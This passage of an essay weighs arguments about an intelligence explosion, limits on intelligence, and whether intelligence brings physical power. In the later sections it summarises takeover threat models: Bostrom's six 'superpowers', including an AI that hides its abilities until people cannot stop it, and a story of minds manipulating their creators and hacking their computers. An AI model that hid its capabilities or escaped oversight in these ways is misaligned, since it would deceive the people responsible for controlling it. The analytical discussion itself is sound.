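Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasting and the prediction of protein shapes. Nobody thinks that computers became 33 million times as intelligent between 1972 and 2022, although the number of transistors in them grew by that factor. The chess example depends on the choice of scale, because chess ratings are logarithmic. But the general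 warning is sound, and people who infer gains in intelligence from gains in speed or efficiency need to justify the inference.

Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes the arguments for an explosion. Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He cited Alan Turing as evidence, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person but helped to create the computer. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with a talent for design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent but designed nothing of the kind.

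Bostrom treated the speed of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving, and listed reasons why the difficulty might stay low. For example, an AI might suddenly gain a lot of knowledge by reading the Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has that library and has made only limited progress with it. Companies have since trained models on a large part of the internet, which made the models far more useful but did not suddenly make any of them superintelligent.

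Ord's objection to Chalmers also applies to sceptics. He shows that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth will or won't continue to infinity, because slow growth can be followed by faster growth. So evidence that research is getting harder today counts against an explosion but doesn't rule it out.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists have tried to replace these general arguments with a number. They usually start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

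dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. When λ is below 1, twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AIs. L is then proportional to A, and the right-hand side is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). This is the growth equation again, with r above 1 whenever λ is greater than β.

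The ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort doubles. If AI does the research, a ratio above 1 means that each doubling in efficiency comes sooner than the last. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated the ratio at between 1 and 4 in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, which would be enough for an explosion. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues got a lower figure from the history of computer chess. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) both give estimates for several kinds of AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent estimate and compares the earlier ones.

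| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of AI | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

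Most of the ranges include 1, so the data do not settle whether such a loop would explode. The inputs are also rough. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort on language models by counting published papers, which leaves out ideas from other fields, such as a computer vision technique that today's language models use. They also assumed that software had improved at a constant rate. Another method they tried, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing, implied returns slightly below 1.

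Tadepalli objects to the assumption that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. He thinks no number of first-year students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does with a given amount of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion needs both to grow fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the tasks left to people limit how fast research can go. If it can do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work.

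Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table. He divided the yearly growth rate of software efficiency, 0.92, by that of research staff at the leading companies, 0.86. For capability he used METR's time horizons and estimated returns of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. He then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The 49% figure depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. Explosions occurred in none of the draws from the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those from the fastest fifth.

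### Chips, experiments and coordination

The figures in the table leave out a possible shortage of computing power for experiments. AI researchers have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing and a third on people. If AI multiplied the researchers but not the chips, then in a standard model the returns would fall to a third of their former value. All their estimates would then be below 1, and the improvement would not keep accelerating.

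That calculation assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for missing chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how much it can. They used data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input replaces another. If it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a lack of additional chips, and an explosion is possible if the returns are high enough. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research advanced, in which case people could have caused one without any help from AI.

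They got two opposite answers from the same data. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers could replace chips easily. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, it was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all. The results differ because computing power has become much cheaper, but the largest models have grown faster than its price has fallen, so a full-size experiment costs more than it used to.

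The data can't show which version of the model is right, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the researchers had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The disagreement is over whether experiments on small models show what will work on large ones. If AIs doing research became much better than people at learning from small experiments, even the pessimistic version of the model would allow far more progress.

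Coordination might also limit the number of useful researchers. No number of new engineers could double a factory's output in the next ten minutes, because some steps have to follow others. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the usual models leave out this constraint and allow any speed of progress, given enough researchers. A million copies of one AI might also share blind spots and keep having the same ideas.

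In Trammell's own model, an explosion goes ahead as usual if ways of dividing up research improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if they improve too slowly, growth stays exponential. Hardly anyone has studied this question, and he suggests testing it by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

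The estimates so far hold the supply of chips fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, better software helps research in other fields, including hardware, and a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of other research, growth reaches infinity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. The six-year date depends on the equations continuing to hold until then, and Ord's theorem gives a reason to expect them to fail sooner, since chip factories can't keep shortening the time each round takes towards zero.

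Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* separately estimates the chance that each loop could keep progress accelerating. It gives about 50% for software improvements alone, 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for building more chips. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest a problem for anyone who expects a sudden takeoff, because the loops most likely to keep accelerating depend on factories and are also the slowest.

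Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that an explosion in software would compress more than three years of progress at recent rates into less than one year, and only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Ten years of progress in one would be an upheaval, but people would have months to see it coming, whereas the takeoff Tim Urban imagined took only an afternoon.

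## Whether intelligence has a ceiling

Claim 4 is that intelligence has no ceiling that matters. Some ceilings certainly exist, because mathematicians and physicists have found limits that apply to every possible machine and mind. Most of these are so far above human abilities that people who expect AI to become all-powerful can accept them without changing their view much. Lower ceilings would matter more, but people know much less about them.

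### Limits for every possible mind

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write another program, D, which reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D then runs for ever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs for ever". When run on its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible, so H can't exist.

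The proof works however clever H is, so an AI could not escape this limit by rewriting itself. Mathematicians study the limit using the simple imaginary computers in Turing's paper, and it appears in surprisingly small versions of them. In 2024 an online group proved that, among the machines with five internal states that eventually stop, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. For machines with about 750 states, nobody can settle the same question from the standard axioms of mathematics (assuming that the axioms are consistent). But this rarely troubles engineers, because they don't need to analyse every possible program and can write their own to be easy to check.

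The speed of light limits how large a single mind can usefully be. Light takes about 43 milliseconds to travel the diameter of the Earth. If a computer filled the Earth's orbit, a signal would take almost 17 minutes to travel from one side to the other, and at least 33 minutes to make the round trip. The computer would have enormous capacity, but it would work more like a civilization than like one person thinking.

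Thinking also uses energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The 20 watts that a human brain uses would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely around 10¹⁵ operations a second, so physics allows far more thinking on the same power. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid even this limit.

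In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the physical limits of a computer that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. A system with energy E can perform at most 4E/h operations a second, where h is Planck's constant. If the computer's whole mass counts as energy, the limit is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, with a memory of about 10³¹ bits. This "ultimate laptop" would be hundreds of millions of degrees hot, and nobody expects to build one. But its speed is roughly 10³⁵ times the brain's, so this limit would not keep AI near the human level.

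Chaos is a more practical limit, because extra computing power does little to overcome it. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors keep doubling. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, then measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only ten doublings, or twenty days. The real atmosphere is probably worse. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as single clouds, double much faster than errors in large ones. Each improvement in the measurements then extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the forecast stays below a few weeks however good the instruments are.

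Chaos limits prediction more than it limits control. A cyclist stays upright by making small corrections, without having to predict the whole ride. Similarly, a mind that could keep correcting its course would need only short forecasts.

### Problems that are easy to check and hard to solve

In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone with a list of the distances could check its length. It took another fourteen months, and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, to prove that no shorter trip existed, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*

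NP is the class of problems where a correct "yes" answer comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, if the question is whether a route shorter than 900 kilometres exists, an 800-kilometre route proves that it does. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is NP-hard if a quick way to solve it would give a quick way to solve every problem in NP. Whether P and NP are the same is the most famous open question in computer science. Most experts think they differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

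The standard example of a hard problem is 3-SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether a row of on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a long list. Each condition mentions three switches, for example that switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying them all. If Lloyd's ultimate laptop had been running since the Big Bang and needed only one operation for each setting, it could have tried every setting of about 227 switches. A billion such laptops could have handled about 30 more switches.

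Some critics have argued that self-improvement must reach a limit because the difficulty of the task grows too fast. The novelist Ramez Naam suggested in 2014 that the difficulty of designing a mind might rise much faster than the mind's intelligence, so that each smarter AI would find the next step harder. This might be true, but nobody has shown that designing a better AI is NP-hard. A designer also needs to find only an improvement, not the best possible design.

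Perfect answers are often unnecessary. Within three months of Helsgaun's discovery, researchers had proved that his route through Sweden, at 855,597 units, was at most 69 units longer than the shortest possible one. A delivery company would have been content with a gap of less than 0.01 percent. NP-hardness also describes the worst cases, and many practical cases are much easier.

For other problems, though, even a fairly good answer is hard to find. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Shtetl-Optimized* that the proof implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than one of the main existing methods.

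### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Any argument from NP-hardness depends on conjectures about how hard these problems are, and AI recently refuted one of the most important, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Methods faster than trying every setting already existed, but they only made c smaller.

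On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm, found by one of its AI models, that breaks this limit. Anthropic released its own a few hours later. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on October 16 with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Both companies supplied computer-checked proofs. The algorithms can also count how many settings of the switches work.

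The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from less important factors, it is

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

Under ETH, the exponent would have to grow in proportion to n, but here it grows slightly more slowly, because log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n increases. That fraction falls by only about 7% between a million switches and a billion, and for it to fall to half its value at a million, the puzzle would need more switches than there are atoms in the observable universe. The result is a great discovery about what is possible in principle, but for now it has almost no practical use. Ryan Williams, who had doubted ETH for years, called it "still a theoretical result" in an interview for The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), although he thought it might lead to much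 more efficient ways of computing.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) hurt theorists more than it helped engineers. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 published papers relied on ETH. One result that lost its support concerns finding k people who all know one another in a group of n. The obvious method is to try every possible set of k people, and ETH implied that no method could be fundamentally faster. That conclusion might still be true, as Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity, but it now needs another proof.

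The new algorithm does not help with every NP problem. A programmer can translate the travelling salesman problem, the general form of Helsgaun's, into 3-SAT, but the translation needs so many extra switches that the new algorithm saves no time. The fastest known method still takes about 2ⁿ steps for n places.

P versus NP remains open. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says that after the refutation of ETH he lowered his confidence that P and NP differ to 95%, from 97%. He raised it to 96% in November, when AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a similar statement about formulas made of additions and multiplications. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, warn that everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets would be at risk if AI solved the problem. That danger would arise only if P and NP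 were the same and the new method were fast in practice. A method that took n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps would count as fast by the definition but would be useless.

AI has also proved new limits on computing, including one on the matrix multiplication that training a language model requires. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, and many experts hoped for a method with an exponent close to 2. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI released a proof in November that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, so no superintelligence will find a method with a lower exponent for very large matrices.

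Quantum computers would not remove such limits in general either. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses another AI proof from that month, which ruled out a class of large quantum speed-ups that most experts had already doubted.

Some problems are hard whether or not P equals NP. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in a version of chess on boards of any size takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. An argument that computational hardness limits superintelligence should rest on proven results like this one or name the unproven conjecture it depends on. People who relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in September 2026 were making a respectable scientific assumption that was false.

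### Whether people could understand a superintelligence

Intelligence might also have a ceiling in the kinds of things a mind can understand. Vinge suspected that a dog's mind would never produce a human insight even if it ran extremely fast, and people often assume that a superintelligence would be as far above humans as humans are above dogs. The novelist Greg Egan and the physicist David Deutsch think this assumption is mistaken.

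Their argument starts from another of Turing's discoveries. Once a computer can carry out a few basic operations, it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Egan's example was his Amiga 500, a 1980s home computer. If he were patient and swapped enough floppy disks, it could do any calculation that his much newer computer could. He suspects that minds are similar, and that humans have crossed a threshold of general reasoning that dogs have not. If so, a person with enough time and a very large notebook could understand whatever an advanced alien had to explain.

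Deutsch makes a similar case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people "universal explainers". If a person lacks the speed or memory to follow an explanation, technology can supply it. In his view, saying that some explanations would still be beyond people amounts to saying that part of the world can't be explained at all. He thinks knowledge can grow for ever, and that people can take part in that growth.

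The argument is weakest where it moves from computers to minds. Someone could carry out every step of a program with a pencil without knowing what it does, so being able to run a program is not the same as understanding it. There might also be a further threshold beyond the one the argument describes. But nobody has described a kind of understanding that a patient human reasoner could not reach even in principle, so people who believe in one are also guessing.

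Recent AI proofs are the best available test of whether people can catch up with a machine's discoveries. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, found OpenAI's proof impossible to read without help from AI. She thought it relied on a bizarre new construction. The refutation of ETH was easier to understand. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary one of 18 pages, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The main ideas were Mazor and Pass's own, although they used ChatGPT extensively. So far, people have been able to catch up when they had time and good notes, as Egan would expect.

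Even if Egan and Deutsch are right that people can eventually understand everything, a mind with no deeper kind of understanding could still be far ahead of everyone in practice. A person who did one operation a second would need about 32 million years to do what a computer running at 10¹⁵ operations a second does in one second. A program can also make copies of itself that study different subjects and then pool what they learn.

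Whether intelligence has a ceiling may also depend on the field. Davidmanheim points out in *Davidmanheim's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2025) that people can follow most of what a superhuman chess program does because it is still playing chess. Other fields might allow far stranger solutions.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, attacked the idea of a scale of intelligence in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people could not do. Kelly also argued that human minds are not truly general, that engineers have to trade one ability against another, and that there is no evidence that any dimension of intelligence is infinite.

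The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar argument, and the blogger Scott Alexander replied to him in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Alexander points to a joke paper from 2017 that used the same reasoning to prove that no machine could be larger than a human, since size has many dimensions and a snake, for example, is longer than a person but not as tall. Words such as "bigger" and "smarter" are vague in close cases but still clear in extreme ones, such as when we say a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

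Alexander also cites evidence that the dimensions tend to go together. A single factor explains about 80% of the differences between AI models' scores on a typical test, whether of grammar, general knowledge or programming. He accepts that AI is much better at some things than others, but expects that if it keeps improving, it will become better than people even at the things it does relatively badly.

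Alexander's reply refutes the claim that superhuman intelligence makes no sense. It is weaker as a forecast, because AI companies train their models on similar data in similar ways, which may be why the scores rise together. Some abilities, such as judging which research is worth doing, have lagged well behind.

Kelly's argument works better against figures such as Tim Urban's 170,000 times human intelligence. Even how much bigger a ship is than a person depends on whether you compare length, volume or weight. If intelligence has many dimensions, it may also have many ceilings, some as low as the one in noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly.

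### How far above us the ceiling might be

Alexander thinks that AI progress will level off eventually, but that nobody has a compelling argument for where. This counts equally against people who expect progress to stop near the human level and people who are sure it won't stop until AI can do anything.

There are good reasons to think the ceiling is above human intelligence. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that humans are probably close to the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilization, because our ancestors started one as soon as they were clever enough. A neuron can fire about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at billions of cycles a second. Signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second in the brain and at more than half the speed of light in an optical cable. A computer can also be as large as a warehouse, because it doesn't have to fit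 inside a skull.

Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics and the principles of computation might limit intelligence, but saw little reason to think that humans were near the limit. He thought machines might eventually be as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. These arguments show there is room for better hardware and probably for better minds, but not how much the extra intelligence would achieve.

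The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave the idea of a ceiling an exact meaning. In 2007 he and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1.

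Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. It considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, favours the short ones, and chooses the action with the best expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because that would require solving Turing's halting problem. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter discussed whether intelligence might have an upper bound like AIXI's score, which could still be far above human level.

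Even AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible, would not know everything. If it had to choose between two identical doors, one leading to a reward and the other to its destruction, and had seen nothing that indicated which was which, it could only guess.

### Lower ceilings

Even an optimal reasoner would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", as Ord puts it. It would still need to run experiments, and it could lose a game if it started at a large enough disadvantage. It might also be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents. A child who chooses rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die will, on average, do as well as any opponent who can't see the die.

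Such a reasoner would not know all the consequences of its own beliefs either. Many formal theories of knowledge imply that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic also knows every theorem that follows from them. No real mind does, because working out the theorems takes time. Philosophers call this the problem of "logical omniscience", and Aaronson discusses it in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*.

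An AI might stop improving long before it became an optimal reasoner. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including the supply of matter and energy. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and growth beyond it would be slow. The volume an AI could reach would increase at most with the cube of time, so it could double its resources quickly at first, but each later doubling would take longer.

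The type of hardware may also set a ceiling. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that chips of the present kind could become at most about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were then. That would still allow enormous progress, but it is far below the limit Lloyd calculated. Similarly, the best possible neural network might use its computing power much less effectively than some other type of program that nobody has invented.

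Training data may run out sooner. Much of what people know is never written down, including how to do many kinds of manual work and what everybody in a particular office takes for granted. An AI could be brilliant in general and still be poor at skills it had no way to learn. It could stall even earlier if its initial design had a flaw that it was not clever enough to correct.

Ord notes that people who discuss self-improving AI sometimes assume that it would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat it as perfectly rational or all-knowing. If a lower ceiling stopped it first, the AI might still be far more intelligent than any human, but it would have particular weaknesses. Two AIs with different initial designs might also stop at different levels.

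## Whether intelligence gives power over the physical world

Claim 5 is that enough intelligence can do anything. An AI is a program on a computer, so it can affect the rest of the world only through machines it controls and people who do what it wants. People who accept claim 5 still expect a superintelligence to gain power very quickly. They argue that it would need little evidence to learn how the world works, and could get people to build things for it without understanding them.

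### Learning a lot from a little

The best-known argument about evidence is a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one at a time, about once a second. Each change gives astronomers one bit of information, and they have 4,194,304 bits when the changes stop after a month and a half. After years of study, scientists have two rival theories. A second batch arrives ten years after the first and fits only the theory that the bits form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Later pictures show how the objects move.

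After thousands of years, people realise that some of the objects are living beings trying to teach them the word "rock". Humanity lives in a simulation on the beings' computer and thinks far faster than the beings do. People study the beings' psychology, talk them into providing internet access and break into their computers. They work out how to predict the shapes of the local equivalent of proteins, then pay an unsuspecting being to mix the contents of some vials that arrive by post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better ones. This takes humanity half a billion years, but only three days pass for the beings.

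In this story, humanity stands for the AI and the slow beings stand for us. Yudkowsky was answering people who say that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from a given amount of data. He agrees, but argues that the limit is far above what human scientists achieve. On average, one bit of data can at best halve the number of equally likely explanations, so thirty bits are enough to pick one explanation out of a billion, and a single photograph contains millions of bits. He concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple.

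The same arithmetic shows why intelligence cannot replace data altogether. Someone who rules out only a quarter of the remaining explanations with each observation needs about 72 observations to pick one out of a billion. A perfect reasoner who gets one bit from each observation, enough to rule out half the remaining explanations, needs 30, and more intelligence would not reduce that number.

The observations must also contain the information needed to answer the question. In three frames of ordinary video, a dropped apple falls about two centimetres. At the Earth's surface, the predictions of Einstein's theory and Newton's differ by roughly one part in a billion. Over two centimetres, that is less than the width of an atom, which is too small for any webcam to detect.

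Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider general relativity, perhaps not as its favourite explanation. This is more plausible, because mathematicians had already invented the geometry that Einstein used. A reader of Understanding AI adds in a comment that Newton's gravity is odd in itself, since it acts instantly over any distance, and that the arguments against this came mostly from thought experiments. But to build something, an AI has to know which theory is right, and a long list that includes it is much less useful. Even in the story, physicists have to make a major change to their best theory after seeing the third picture.

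AI has since shown that data can contain far more than people notice. In 2025 Scott Alexander tested how well an OpenAI model could tell where a photo was taken, and it correctly placed a picture of rocky ground in a particular part of Nepal. But the model had already learned from an enormous number of pictures and descriptions, so it did not work out the geography of the Himalayas from one photo.

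### Technology that looks like magic

Alexander introduced his test with an imaginary argument, which the SSC Podcast (2025) summarizes. In it, some writers picture a superintelligence doing seemingly magical things, such as building nanomachines from simple components. More sober people object that this might be physically impossible. The first group replies that a chimpanzee in a tree might feel equally safe from humans, because it could never predict ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

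Yudkowsky has often made the same point with an air conditioner. If somebody sent the plans for one to the eleventh century, a craftsman who followed them exactly would still be astonished when cold air came out, because nobody at the time knew how compressing a gas and letting it expand could move heat. The machine would look like magic to him, even though it obeyed the laws of physics and he could examine every part of it.

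Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop this argument in the chapter "We'd Lose" of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *Resources for Chapter 6* on the book's website, the chapter answers the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. They reply that it would not have to, because people have not discovered everything those laws allow. This is surely true, and the surprises are likely to be greatest in the subjects people understand least, such as the brain.

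However, such inventions, including wifi, Tim Urban's example, took more than thinking. Even with the plans, the craftsman would need a suitable gas, airtight seals and a source of power. Helicopters came after many prototypes that crashed or never left the ground, and for most of the time humans have existed, they could not have built one either.

Bostrom was more specific about how an AI might gain power. Idle Words gives the list from his 2014 book of six things an AI would have to master to take over the world:

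- improving its own intelligence
- planning strategy
- manipulating people
- hacking
- researching new technology
- making money

Bostrom called a skill a "superpower" if an AI was far better at it than everybody else. Each superpower can help an AI get the others. For example, an AI that was very good at hacking could steal money, use it to rent more computers and improve itself. In his scenario, the AI hides its abilities while it prepares, and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it.

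None of the six gives an AI direct power over matter. An AI could use them to get hold of factories and weapons, but only ones that people had already built or could build for it. They are also advantages over people, so they would help an AI dominate the world much more than they would help it become omnipotent. An AI with all six could outwit every government and still be unable to cure a disease that nobody had studied.

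Predictions of overwhelming power often refer only to power over other people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first country or company with superintelligence to be able to disable all its rivals easily, using swarms of drones, new weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that would prevent retaliation. Malo Bourgon, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, similarly told Clearer Thinking that whoever had such an AI would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else. Such an advantage does not require unlimited power, just as an army with guns can defeat one with swords without being invincible.

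### Experiments take time

In his 2008 essay "Thinkism", Kevin Kelly coined the term for the belief that problems remain unsolved only because nobody has thought hard enough about them. He repeated the argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). He wrote that no intelligence could discover how the human body works by reading and thinking about all the existing research, because that research doesn't contain the necessary data. Somebody has to do experiments, which often give contradictory results and lead to more experiments. Many take months or years because cells and animals grow at their own pace.

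Computer simulations only partly solve this problem. Kelly pointed out in the 2008 essay that researchers have to check a simulation against the real thing, and a faster simulation doesn't speed up the real thing. He also argued that even much cleverer physicists would learn nothing new about the smallest particles without a collider.

The protein folding problem is a good test of his argument. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shape of a protein in minutes, whereas finding it in a laboratory can take months or years. The work won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Computing did replace many experiments here. But AlphaFold had to learn from about 170,000 protein structures that researchers had worked out by experiment over several decades.

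In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei tries to estimate how much such obstacles matter. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. (Humanity in Yudkowsky's story thinks about 60 billion times as fast as the beings outside.) Amodei rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days, since intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He also rejects the idea that it would add very little.

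Amodei's argument is about what economists call marginal returns, the benefit of adding a little more of one thing while everything else stays the same. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. He thinks that when intelligence becomes plentiful, slow experiments, missing data, laws and habits will similarly hold back progress.

A simple formula, which is not Amodei's own, shows how this could work:

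output = 2 / (1/I + 1/X)

Here I is the amount of intelligence and X is everything else that a project needs, such as laboratories and materials. If both are 1, output is 1. If I rises to a million and X stays the same, output is slightly less than 2. If X then doubles, output nearly doubles. Under this formula, a superintelligence would achieve most by increasing X, for example by designing faster laboratory equipment. Other formulas, in which intelligence can fully replace the other inputs, have no such limit, and nobody knows which kind best describes science as a whole.

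Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of the obstacles over time. He guesses that it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. His main evidence is that a few discoveries drive much of the progress, and that people could have made some of them much earlier. For example, researchers had known about the CRISPR immune system in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, even though this didn't require a new collider or a decades-long experiment.

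But he doubts that even this AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year. He finds it easier to imagine 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because researchers can run many experiments at the same time, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Some readers thought Amodei had underestimated AI. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a commenter saw no reason why AI should stop at the level of the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei had already addressed this in a footnote. He expects AI to keep making itself more intelligent, but thinks this would affect other sciences less than people imagine because the extra intelligence would run into the same obstacles. His argument is convincing where an experiment takes a fixed minimum time, but less so where progress depends on choosing the right experiment, since a more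 intelligent AI might need far fewer attempts.

Others argue that an AI could put off dealing with the physical world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, points out in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that AI research needs only computers, not robots or test tubes, so an AI could become much more intelligent before it had to do any laboratory work. This is a good reply to people who think slow biological processes would prevent an intelligence explosion, but cells would still grow no faster after the explosion than before it.

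### Tools, materials and stubborn animals

In his 2016 talk, Cegłowski mostly objected that intelligence is not enough to make others cooperate. He said Stephen Hawking, though vastly more intelligent than his cat, could not have got it into a carrier if it did not want to go. Einstein could have tried to force a cat in, but his intelligence would not have helped him much. Cegłowski's third example was the Australian army's campaign against emus in the 1930s, which failed because the emus scattered.

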